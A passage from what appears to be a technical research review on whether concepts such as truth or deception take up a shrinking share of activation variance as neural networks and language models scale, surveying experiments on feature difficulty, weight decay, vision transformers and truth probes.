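Even before training, a linear classifier can read the easy feature from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, whereas the network takes much longer to learn the hard feature. To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, and only then added the easy one. The hard feature accounted for more variance at first, but the easy feature quickly overtook it. The final gap was narrower than when the networks learned both features together.

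Much of the remaining gap comes from the different ways a network can compute a hard feature. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods create different intermediate features, and a regression on the final answer misses some of their variance. To include it, the researchers regressed the activations on a separate label for each possible pattern of the relevant bits (16 patterns for a four-bit feature). The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together, but vanished when it had learned the hard feature first. In some of those hard-first cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature's.

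So a concept's label can account for a small share of the variance even when the features the model uses to compute the concept account for much more. For example, a model might compute whether a speaker is lying from separate features for what the speaker believes and what the speaker says. A regression on the label "lying" could miss most of the variance of both features.

Rarer features also held less variance. Networks learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. They classified all four correctly, but the rarer feature in each pair held less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features in effect receive more training updates, so networks learn them earlier. Part of the gap, however, follows from how variance is calculated. If the class means are equally far apart, a feature's variance is proportional to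 p(1−p), where p is its prevalence. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would have 36% as much variance. The comparison does not separate this effect from any difference in how strongly the network represents the two features.

The researchers found two further effects in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. Some learned to answer questions about artificially generated English sentences. Just before the output, a noun's identity accounted for more of the variance than whether it was singular or plural, and the sentence's sentiment, which had three values, accounted for more than its tense, which had two. This may be because each possible answer has its own output unit. A label with more values also has more dimensions,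 which raises the maximum share it can have, so the shares of yes-or-no and many-valued concepts are not directly comparable.

Other transformers read a string of letters and output eight yes-or-no answers about it, in an order that varied at random between datasets. Features that came earlier in the output generally held more variance in the decoder's last layer, while order had little effect in the encoder. The ranking of features could also depend on the layer. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, held the most variance at the end of the decoder, but the maximum nesting depth held the most at the end of the encoder. Across training runs on this task, a feature's share of variance had no clear correlation with the network's accuracy on it, although accuracy varied too little for a strong test.

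### Learning more features

In the basic experiment, the easy feature's variance grew far beyond its initial level while the network was learning the hard feature, long after the network had mastered the easy one. Under simple dilution, the easy feature's variance would have stayed the same. The growth was especially clear when accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. Lampinen and colleagues divided the variance at every point in training by the same total, measured at the end, so the growth was absolute.

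In one network that the researchers examined unit by unit, the units that ended up with the most variance from the hard feature had started with the most from the easy one. These units' easy-feature variance grew as they took on the hard feature. The researchers call this a cooperative pressure but do not explain it. Learning a new feature can therefore increase both an old feature's variance and the total variance, which are the numerator and denominator of the old feature's share.

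A second experiment trained each network on four features drawn from five levels of difficulty. When more of the features were easy, the others had smaller shares of the variance. Including more hard features tended to raise the shares of all the simpler ones. The same inflation could explain this increase, but so could dilution, because each extra hard feature replaced one that would probably have held more variance. Accuracy also varied, because the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were easy.

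Lampinen and colleagues also varied the number of features, training networks on one hard feature and between one and four easy ones. They measured where the hard feature ranked among the principal components, not its share of variance. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third component. Each additional easy feature moved it down one place, so with four it appeared in the sixth. The researchers expect that in a network with hundreds of features, some complex but important ones would be invisible in ordinary plots. Four data points are few for that extrapolation, but the trend is consistent with dilution by easier features.

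*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) also varies the number of things a network learns, training models on one, two or three of seven geometric tasks, such as computing a distance or an angle. The similarity between different models' activations rose substantially from one task to two and then levelled off in the later layers, but this similarity doesn't measure whether any one quantity's share of the variance fell.

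The amount of training data may affect a concept's share of variance separately from model size. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) works out the best activations for a family of tasks that depend on the same hidden variables. These activations give little variance to the less informative variables when data are scarce, and more when data are abundant. Since developers usually train larger models on more data, a minor concept's share could rise even as the shares of dominant concepts fall.

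### Width, depth and exceptions

Lampinen and colleagues also varied the size of the multilayer perceptrons, and all of the networks learned both features well. In most cases, width had little effect on the gap between the easy and hard features. This isn't evidence against dilution, because the wider networks had no new features to learn.

Deeper networks tended to have larger gaps between the easy and hard features' shares, which may matter for language models because larger ones usually have more layers. A gap can widen because the easy feature's share rises, the hard feature's falls, or both. The result therefore suggests that depth makes shares more unequal, not that it makes every share smaller. The researchers saw no dramatic effect of parameter count but cautioned that much larger models might behave differently.

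Networks trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image did not always favour the easiest feature. Colour was the easiest to learn, and shape took the longest. In plain convolutional networks, colour had the largest share of variance at the final pooling layer, which averages over the image. In ResNets, whose residual connections carry each block's input past the block, shape had the largest share there, even though they also learned colour first. When the researchers added two distracting objects to each image and switched to yes-or-no labels, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

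Transformers also have residual connections, so this exception could be relevant to language models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such connections favour features that depend on larger areas of an image or longer stretches of a sequence. However, adding residual connections to the multilayer perceptrons did not remove the preference for the easy feature.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced another exception. Without it, every optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) gave a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With dropout, plain gradient descent and Adagrad still gave this gap, but with most other optimisers, including the widely used Adam, it disappeared or reversed at moderate or high dropout rates. This happened only in networks trained to convergence; when accuracy on the hard feature was still at 90–95%, the easy feature dominated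 under every optimiser. The transformers trained on letter strings kept a fairly consistent preference at every dropout rate, even at convergence.

### Weight decay

Training can also change the learned features' combined share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this with two labels, each a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed random function turned the pair into 256 inputs. They trained two-layer networks, each followed by a linear readout, to recover the labels, some with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and some without. At width 1,024, both kinds compare with the untrained networks mentioned earlier as follows:

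| Network | Forward R² | Labels' share of variance (reverse R²) | Top two components' share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |

The last column gives the maximum share of variance the labels could have. Both trained networks nearly reach it because their top two components are almost entirely linear in the labels. Without weight decay, a fifth of the variance lies in lower components. Weight decay therefore changed the labels' share but hardly changed their position in the spectrum, and decodability stayed the same.

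With weight decay, the labels' share was close to 1 at every width from 4 to 1,024. Without it, the share fell to about 0.7 at intermediate widths.

Kutluozen and colleagues' explanation is that reading a label from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Suppose the output must have a standard deviation of 1. If the label's standard deviation in the activation is 1, the readout needs a weight of 1. If it is 0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. The penalty therefore favours networks that store the label along a high-variance direction.

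A penalty on the readout weights alone would not be enough, because the network could reduce it by scaling up the whole activation, which leaves every share unchanged. Penalizing the earlier weights as well discourages this scaling. Variance unrelated to the labels then increases the penalty without reducing the error, so minimizing the total loss removes it. Kutluozen and colleagues applied weight decay to all the weights, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the readout penalty.

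Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, proved a version of this argument for a simplified model. In this model, the last layer's activations are free variables, optimised together with the readout weights to minimise the squared prediction error plus penalties on the activations and weights. With n targets and positive penalties, the best activations vary in at most n directions, however wide the layer is. Without penalties, infinitely many solutions fit the targets perfectly, and the activations can vary by any amount in directions that don't affect the readout's output. In the researchers' experiments on robot control, simulated driving and estimating age from faces, the activations of real networks also collapsed to about as many dimensions as there were targets. The collapse disappeared when they set weight decay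 to zero.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found the same collapse in several layers before the output. In a network that predicted speed and steering angle from driving images, the collapse appeared with a weight decay of 0.005. At 0.0005 or less, much of the variance stayed outside the top two components, although prediction errors were still low. In another experiment, too much weight decay made the predictions worse.

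Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, without such a penalty, a network's function does little to constrain its activations. They studied two-layer linear networks because they could write down every solution exactly. Networks that computed the same function could have almost any hidden activations, including a set that traced the outline of an elephant. Requiring the smallest possible weights fixed the activations up to rotation and reflection, and so fixed every variance share. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also made the activations reflect the task, but requiring low error on new data did not.

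Weight decay does not protect any single target from dilution, however. In the solution that Andriopoulos and colleagues derived, if the targets are uncorrelated, the activation variance devoted to target j is proportional to

σⱼ − √c

where σⱼ is the target's standard deviation and c is the product of the two penalties. If n targets have equal variance, each therefore has a share of 1/n. Going from two targets to 200 would cut each one's share from 50% to 0.5%, although a linear probe could still read all of them perfectly. The targets together would hold all the variance in both cases.

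The same solution drops any target whose variance is below c, so the network always predicts that target's average. A yes-or-no target has a variance of 0.25 if it is present in half the inputs and about 0.01 if it is present in 1%, so the rarer target would be dropped at a value of c about 25 times smaller. In this model, strong weight decay removes rare concepts altogether, so they lose decodability as well as variance.

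### Applying the results to language models

These experiments can establish causes because the researchers chose the features and changed the training conditions themselves. Learning order and weight decay changed variance shares while accuracy stayed at or near its maximum. In a pretrained language model, a concept's difficulty, frequency and when the model learned it usually vary together, so any of them could explain a small share.

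A language model's concepts may not behave like the features in these experiments. The small networks had to output each feature directly, whereas a language model has to predict the next token and may represent a concept such as deception only as a step towards that. A language model's concepts are also correlated, while Lampinen and colleagues made their features statistically independent. They note that their tasks involved much less context than language modelling. They also note that training on complex tasks usually stops before full convergence, so they expect large models to resemble the earlier stages of their experiments, when easy features dominated most consistently.

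The weight-decay results are harder to apply to language models. In the driving network, a tenfold reduction in weight decay prevented the collapse, so the effect in a language model could depend heavily on its training settings. A language model also has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so even a complete collapse onto its targets could leave thousands of dimensions in use, with a small share of the variance for each concept.

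The most direct test of dilution in a trained network would increase width and the number of learned features together while measuring each feature's share of variance, and none of these experiments did this. The series with one to four easy features came closest, but it tracked the hard feature's position in the spectrum and stopped at five features in total.

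## Measurements of variance in pretrained models of different sizes

Comparing models of different sizes within a pretrained family roughly approximates the missing experiment, because the larger models are usually wider and have learned more features. But researchers can't choose or list those features, and width, depth and training often change together. Few researchers have measured the same concept's share of variance at several model sizes, and the clearest example is in vision models.

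### Object positions in three vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues compared the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. They ran each model on their SVG-World scenes, 10,000 in each of two drawing styles, and recorded the final activation at the token that summarises the image. The labels for each scene were the coordinates of four people and two animals, 12 numbers in all.

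| | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Forward R² | 0.855 | 0.91 | 0.914 |
| Positions' share of variance (reverse R²) | 0.257 | 0.188 | 0.169 |
| Share divided by its ceiling | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The positions' share of the variance fell by a third from the small model to the large one, while a probe decoded the positions slightly better. Because the researchers drew the coordinates independently, the shares of the 12 coordinates add up to the total. The average coordinate therefore held about 2.1% of the variance in the small model and 1.4% in the large one.

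The architecture alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the share in untrained copies hardly changed with size. A flatter spectrum doesn't explain it either, because the share fell almost as much relative to its ceiling. Most of the drop came between the small and base models, which have the same number of layers, so greater depth isn't needed to explain it. The differences are much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of images, but there is only one trained model per size, so the variation in the share between training runs is unknown.

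Width grew 2.7-fold from the small model to the large one, while the share fell only 1.5-fold. If the background variance is spread evenly across dimensions, a probe can keep its accuracy when the share falls in proportion to 1/width, so the slower fall here is consistent with the rise in forward R². The ratio of other variance to variance that was linear in the positions rose from 2.9 in the small model to 4.9 in the large one.

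Newly learned features could account for the extra variance, as dilution predicts, but so could a more curved representation of the positions. Reverse R² counts only the part of the activation that changes linearly with the label. If activations follow a curve as an object moves across the image, the variance due to curvature is counted as other variance, even though it depends entirely on position. A single yes-or-no concept doesn't have this problem, because its two class means always lie on a line.

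Position information hardly shifted toward lower-variance components. Spectral concentration, the fraction of a component's variance that is linear in the positions, averaged over the top 12 components, fell by only about a tenth. In the base model, the top 17 components contained 90% of the variance that the positions predict, while untrained copies needed 55–59 components to reach 90%. The probes also did not become more dependent on drawing style. When the researchers trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.48 in the three models.

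Other choices changed the share about as much as size did. The base model's share, measured with the average over image patches mentioned earlier, is higher than the small model's share at the summary token. Three other transformers of the base size, trained by different methods, had shares of 0.174 (CLIP), 0.186 (DeiT) and 0.224 (DINOv2). A comparison between sizes is therefore only informative if the training method and the readout stay the same, as they did here. This comparison covers only one model family and one kind of label, the position of a cartoon dolphin, so the result may not hold for very different concepts such as deception.

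### Training can also lower a share

Kutluozen and colleagues also found better decoding alongside a smaller share of variance in some of their other vision results, but these compared untrained and trained networks of the same size. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background, training raised the base DINOv3 model's forward R² from 0.16 to 0.42 and cut the factors' share of variance from 0.61 to 0.09. On MPI3D, which shows an object on a robot arm, forward R² rose from 0.61 to 0.85 and the share fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

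The untrained networks had high shares because their activations varied in very few directions, and the labelled factors, such as position and size, accounted for much of that variation. Training added other variance, and on MPI3D the participation ratio, a count of the directions that hold substantial variance, rose from 3.1 to 19.8. When the shares are divided by the ceiling, the trained model's is higher than the untrained model's on MPI3D (0.53 versus 0.42) but still much lower on dSprites. CLIP was an exception, as its share on dSprites rose with training from 0.09 to 0.17.

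Results on photographs were closer to those from SVG-World. The researchers used 20,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Together, the attributes accounted for 17% of the variance in the base DINOv3 model and 19% in CLIP, compared with 7% and 11% in untrained copies. Both trained models reached 28% of their ceiling. Because these attributes are yes-or-no concepts in natural images, they are more like the concepts of interest in language models, but the researchers tested only one size of each model.

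### Token categories in language models

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measures something close to a variance share in 14 language models: GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion, and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 3 billion. It groups activations by token and then groups the tokens into broad categories. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

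total = variance within each token + variance between tokens of one category + variance between categories

The between-category variance divided by the total is the reverse R² of a regression from category labels to activations. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, differences between categories accounted for 4.3–12% of the variance, differences between tokens within a category for 4–13%, and differences between contexts for the same token for 79–91%. In GPT-2 XL, categories accounted for 28% and contexts for 69%, but the paper reports a problem with its token averages.

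The category share therefore stayed within the same band across a hundredfold range of Pythia parameter counts. The band is wide enough to contain a nearly threefold decline, so this doesn't rule out dilution, but it does rule out a share that shrinks in inverse proportion to parameter count. The paper suggests that the split depends on how much information each level carries about the text, which is a property of the corpus rather than the model.

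A clustering algorithm found these categories, and they match parts of speech only partially. Clustering picks out groups that lie far apart, so it favours categories with a large share of the variance at every model size. A concept defined independently of the representations, such as truth, is not selected this way, so its share could shrink as models scale even if the share of the best available clusters does not.

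### Word-level concepts and the output vocabulary

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) measured where concepts lie in a spectrum, using 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It took 27 concepts from lists of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as verb form, grammatical number or language. For each concept, it averaged the difference in final-layer activations between the two words in each pair.

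Their spectrum comes from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into predictions. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation. The researchers found the directions along which these rows vary most and least. A "low-variance" direction in their results is one along which the rows differ little, even if the activations vary a lot along it.

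They calculated what fraction of a concept direction's squared length, or energy, lies along each of these directions. They then plotted cumulative energy against cumulative variance, starting with the highest-variance direction. The curve follows the diagonal if the energy is proportional to the variance, and runs below it if the energy lies mostly in the low-variance directions. The Gini deviation is the area between the curve and the diagonal, counted as negative where the curve is below the diagonal, and it cannot go below −0.5.

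The Gini deviation was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.28, but a random vector would also show much of this deviation. If the top tenth of the directions hold 30% of the variance, a random vector still has on average only a tenth of its energy there, so its curve also runs below the diagonal. Random vectors in these models had Gini deviations of −0.16 to −0.28. The concepts lay further into the tail than random vectors in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference across all 17 was 0.08. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

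Changing the data or the spectrum made little difference. The average was again −0.28 with 15 further categories of word meaning, such as synonyms and animal sounds. The average also stayed negative when the researchers centred the matrix, weighted tokens by frequency or used the input embeddings instead. In the activations, the concepts were near the diagonal at the embedding layer, where the average was −0.01, but the average fell to −0.30 halfway through the network.

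#### Replications with other directions

Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels what they have in common, which could bias the result towards the tail. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods without subtraction. The first used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. The Gini deviation of these features was between −0.23 and −0.28 in two Gemma 2 models and −0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B. The second used the weight vectors of linear probes, whose Gini deviation was −0.17 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.19 in Qwen2.5-3B. The probes were over 99% accurate in both models. The researchers excluded probes on Gemma-2-9B because they performed at or near chance.

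These replications are weaker than they look because they use the diagonal as the baseline. All the values lie within the range for random vectors. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random vectors −0.175, while the averaged word pairs gave −0.272. The replications show that the sign of the result doesn't depend on subtraction, but not that these directions lie further into the tail than expected by chance.

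A separate test supports the idea that directions with little variance can be informative. In eight models, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the directions. The top tenth held 26–40% of the vocabulary variance and the bottom tenth only 1.5–2.6%, but their accuracies differed by at most about five percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64.1% with the top tenth and 62.5% with the bottom tenth. The top tenth gave higher accuracy in six models and the bottom tenth in the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models.

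#### Changes with size

The Qwen families allow a comparison across sizes. The last column of the table subtracts the value for random vectors, so a more negative number means that concepts lie further into the tail relative to random vectors.

| Model | Concepts | Random vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | −0.356 | −0.161 | −0.195 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | −0.282 | −0.172 | −0.110 |
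| Qwen 2.5, 3B | −0.272 | −0.175 | −0.097 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | −0.396 | −0.186 | −0.210 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | −0.346 | −0.207 | −0.139 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | −0.216 | −0.170 | −0.046 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | −0.248 | −0.177 | −0.070 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | −0.312 | −0.186 | −0.126 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | −0.359 | −0.207 | −0.152 |

In Qwen 3, the difference grew with each increase in model size and more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but in Qwen 2.5 it did not consistently rise or fall with size. Four unrelated numbers would consistently rise or fall by chance one time in 12, so the Qwen 3 trend is weak evidence by itself. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the effect is present at every size they tested and neither emerges nor vanishes with scale.

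The apparent decline in Qwen 2.5 on their second measure comes mostly from the measure's upper limit of 1. The measure is the share of vocabulary variance one has to pass, starting from the top, to reach half of a concept's energy. The gap between concepts and random vectors fell from 0.286 in the smallest model to 0.205 in the largest. Concepts were close to 1 in both models, but the value for random vectors rose from 0.711 to 0.790, which reduced the largest possible gap from 0.289 to 0.210.

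Neither measure gives a variance share, because neither depends on the length of the concept direction. If the two classes moved twice as far apart along the same line, the concept's variance would quadruple but its Gini deviation would stay the same. Acharya and colleagues note that the spectrum of the activations themselves might show further structure, and that their results cover single words, not abstract concepts such as honesty.

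### Truth in a single 8B model

The share of variance measured for truth can vary even when the model stays the same. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They calculated the fraction of activation variance along each probe's weight vector at layer 25 of 32, at the last token of the statement. They also found which direction orthogonal to that vector had the most variance.

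| Statements | Variance along the probe | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| One fact ("The city of Paris is in France") | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
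| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

The largest figure is 60 times the smallest, whereas the positions' share in DINOv3 changed only 1.5-fold with size. A comparison that used simple facts in a small model and harder questions in a large one would find a steep fall that scale didn't cause. Even the smallest figure, for the three-step arithmetic probe, is 20 times the 0.024% of variance that the average direction holds in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

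As the brain-imaging example showed, the variance along a probe's weights can be higher or lower than the concept's own share, so these figures are only rough estimates of truth's share of the variance.

Shares of variance are also a poor guide to how well a probe can decode a concept. The probe for counting over two cities was almost perfect with 3.3% of the variance. Counting over five cities and one-step arithmetic had nearly equal shares, 1.1% and 1.0%. The five-city probe had an AUROC of 0.82, and its projected activations for true and false statements were almost indistinguishable, while those for one-step arithmetic were visibly separated.

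Truth's share of the variance also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues plotted the ratio of the variance between the true and false classes to the variance within them. For equal numbers of true and false statements, this ratio is s/(1 − s), where s is truth's share, so both peak at the same layer. That layer differed between kinds of statement. Simple facts became decodable in early to middle layers, and arithmetic only in much later ones.

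The direction a probe finds also changes with depth. In early layers, the direction that best separated true from false affirmative statements classified negated ones backwards. At layer 7, a direction that depends on whether the statement contains "not" explained 38% of the truth-related variance, and a general direction that works for both kinds of statement explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. If a larger model goes through this transition at a different relative depth, comparing it with a smaller model at the middle layer of each could make a difference in where the transition happens look like a difference in the concept's share of variance.

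Poulis and colleagues tested three other models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All four models showed the same difficulty pattern, generalising poorly to the harder counting tasks. The paper reports variance figures only for the 8B model, so its results don't show how the figures change with size.

### Older plots of truth

The idea that truth becomes easier to see in larger models comes largely from plots of principal components. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B on the top two components. True and false statements formed separate groups in both models. Marks and Tegmark had chosen datasets with little variance from anything other than truth, such as sentences of one form about the locations of cities.

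The directions separating true from false statements agreed better across datasets in the 70B model than in the 13B model. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

This change can raise truth's share of the variance on a mixed dataset even if true and false statements stay equally far apart within each dataset. Suppose half the statements use "larger" and half use "smaller". If the gap between true and false is D in one half and −D in the other, the gaps cancel when the halves are pooled, and truth's share along that line is zero. If the gap is D in both halves, the share is positive. A concept that becomes more general with scale can therefore gain a larger share of the variance, whereas dilution would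 shrink its share.

Later work showed how much the plots depend on the curated data. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) made the same kind of plot for LLaMA-3.1-8B. For statements about cities, the true and false groups began to split around layer 8 and were almost separable by layer 14. For two sets of more varied claims, the groups overlapped at every layer, though a probe might still have been able to tell them apart. Marks and Tegmark's plots show whether truth is among the highest-variance directions on a particular dataset, but they give little evidence about its share of variance in ordinary text.

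### The whole spectrum as networks widen

Knowing where extra width puts new variance also helps in judging the dilution argument. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models from scratch with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. Within each size, they varied only the width of the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They tried eight widths, from one to eight times the width of the main activation, and measured the spectrum of the feed-forward layers' hidden units.

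They summarised the spectrum in two ways. Writing λ for the variances along the principal components and p for each one's fraction of the total,

hard rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

soft rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The hard rank, which is the participation ratio, depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, while the soft rank also responds to a long tail of directions with little variance. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both ranks are 10. Jha and Reagen fitted each rank as a power of the feed-forward width.

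| Model | Soft-rank exponent | Hard-rank exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

At these exponents, doubling the width multiplies the soft rank by 1.8 to 2.1 and the hard rank by only 1.3 to 1.5. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds low-variance directions, while the dominant part of the spectrum grows slowly. All three sizes show this pattern, but the hard-rank estimates are very uncertain. In the 250M model, the hard rank at successive widths was 20, 65, 26, 29, 59, 23, 66 and 80, so its exponent could be zero or one.

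The hard rank also limits how much variance a single yes-or-no concept can hold. The concept's share can't exceed the first component's share, which lies between 1/H and 1/√H, where H is the hard rank. This maximum is between 5% and 22% for a layer with a hard rank of 20, and between 1.3% and 11% for one with a hard rank of 80. It may therefore fall as a layer widens, but this isn't certain because the two ranges overlap.

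Jha and Reagen also describe how quickly variance falls across components with a power law, whose exponent they put at about 1.1 to 1.3 for typical LLaMA activations. If individual features followed the same law, dilution would be slow. At an exponent of 1.2, going from 768 to 3,072 dimensions reduces the first component's share only from 23.4% to 21.8%. But a fixed exponent is hard to reconcile with the growth in soft rank. At 1.2, widening from 768 to 6,144 dimensions would roughly double the soft rank, from about 62 to 126, whereas in the 250M model it rose from 221 to 1,777. Either the exponent fell as the layers widened or a single power law describes these spectra poorly.

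These are the hidden units inside the feed-forward layers. Another matrix maps them back to the main activation, where researchers usually place probes, and the extra low-variance directions could shrink or disappear in that step. The exponents also depend on where the architecture normalises its activations. Moving normalisation from before each block to after it reduced the soft-rank exponent to 0.71 in the 70M model and 0.82 in the 130M model.

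Training stage also complicates comparisons between model sizes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Li et al., 2025) tracks the soft rank of the final activation in OLMo models of 1–7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. During training, the soft rank first collapsed, then expanded substantially and later contracted. Two models at different points in this sequence could have different total variances and concept shares for reasons unrelated to their size. Because the soft rank cannot exceed the model's width, the paper also tracks how steeply the spectrum decays, which does not depend on width in this way.

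### Dominant directions and prediction

The extra variance in large models might be less of a distraction than the variance that dominates small ones. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether the distances between activations align better with the subspace that the unembedding matrix reads than with random subspaces of the same size. They did so by a wide margin in the intermediate layers of seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

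In Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even while their predictions improved. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that moved away from the subspace the matrix reads. Removing those directions restored the alignment, so the predictive structure was still there. Similarly, Delisle and Tan found that probes work just as well without the first component.

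If a concept matters for prediction, dominant directions unrelated to prediction would reduce its raw share of variance in the late layers of the smaller models, so its share could be higher in the larger ones. This is only a possible consequence, because Xu measured distances, not the shares of labelled concepts. In November 2026, Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and its main text no longer makes the claim about scale.

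The new version helps interpret the vocabulary spectrum in *Concepts Whisper*. Xu changed the final activations of ten models, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

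This happens because a prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" may be likely, and a small change in the difference between their scores can change which one the model predicts. Such candidates can differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. In all ten models, the difference between the vectors of the two most likely tokens had several times as much of its squared length in these directions as a random vector would. A concept in the tail of the vocabulary spectrum may therefore strongly affect what the model predicts.

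### Where the measurements agree and conflict

| Study | What it measured | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Kutluozen and colleagues | Variance share of object positions | Fell by a third |
| *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* | Variance share of token categories | Stayed within 4–12%, except in one model |
| Acharya and colleagues | Position of word concepts in the vocabulary spectrum | Further into the tail in Qwen 3, no trend in Qwen 2.5 |
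| Marks and Tegmark | Visibility of truth in the top two components | Visible at both sizes, directions agreed better in the larger model |
| Jha and Reagen | Whole spectrum of feed-forward layers | Tail grew faster than the dominant part |
| Xu | Alignment of distances with the output matrix | Kept in wide models, lost in the late layers of narrow ones |

In both the DINOv3 and feed-forward results, extra width adds variance outside the directions that dominated in narrower models or that the labels describe. The vision and truth-probe results also both show that a concept's decodability and its share of variance need not change together.

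The most obvious conflict is between *Concepts Whisper*, where concepts lie in the low-variance tail, and the plots of Marks and Tegmark, where truth appears in the top two components. *Concepts Whisper* orders directions by the variance of the vocabulary's vectors, while Marks and Tegmark order them by the variance of activations. A concept can lie in the tail of the first ordering and at the top of the second if the vocabulary's vectors vary little along its direction and the activations vary a lot. The datasets also differ, since Marks and Tegmark kept everything except truth nearly constant.

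The share falls with scale in DINOv3, whereas truth directions agree better in the larger LLaMA model, because the smaller models differ in how well they already represent the concept. The small DINOv3 model represented positions almost as well as the large one, so the larger model had little room to improve and its added variance lowered the share. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were not yet aligned. While a concept is still becoming more general, its variance on mixed data can grow faster than the total. Once the concept is fully formed, only the total keeps growing. The share would therefore rise and then fall with scale, peaking at a larger model size for harder concepts, but no study has followed one concept across a wide enough range of model sizes to check.

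The stable band for token categories is harder to compare with either result because the clustering can choose new categories in each model, whereas the object coordinates were the same for every DINOv3 model. Token categories may also matter so much for predicting text that they take up a similar share of variance in language models of every size, while nothing in DINOv3's training favours the coordinates of cartoon figures.

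None of these studies computed the variance share of truth or deception at several sizes of one language-model family. Poulis and colleagues' method comes close, because their ratio of between-class to within-class variance converts directly into a share and they ran the same statements through two sizes of Gemma 2. To test whether the share shrinks with scale, researchers would report that ratio at every layer for more sizes, after removing the dimensions with very large activations.

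## Probe accuracy across model sizes

Many researchers have trained probes for deception, truth or evaluation awareness on models of different sizes. Their results measure how well a concept can be decoded, not its share of variance, so they help show whether probes keep working as models grow.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

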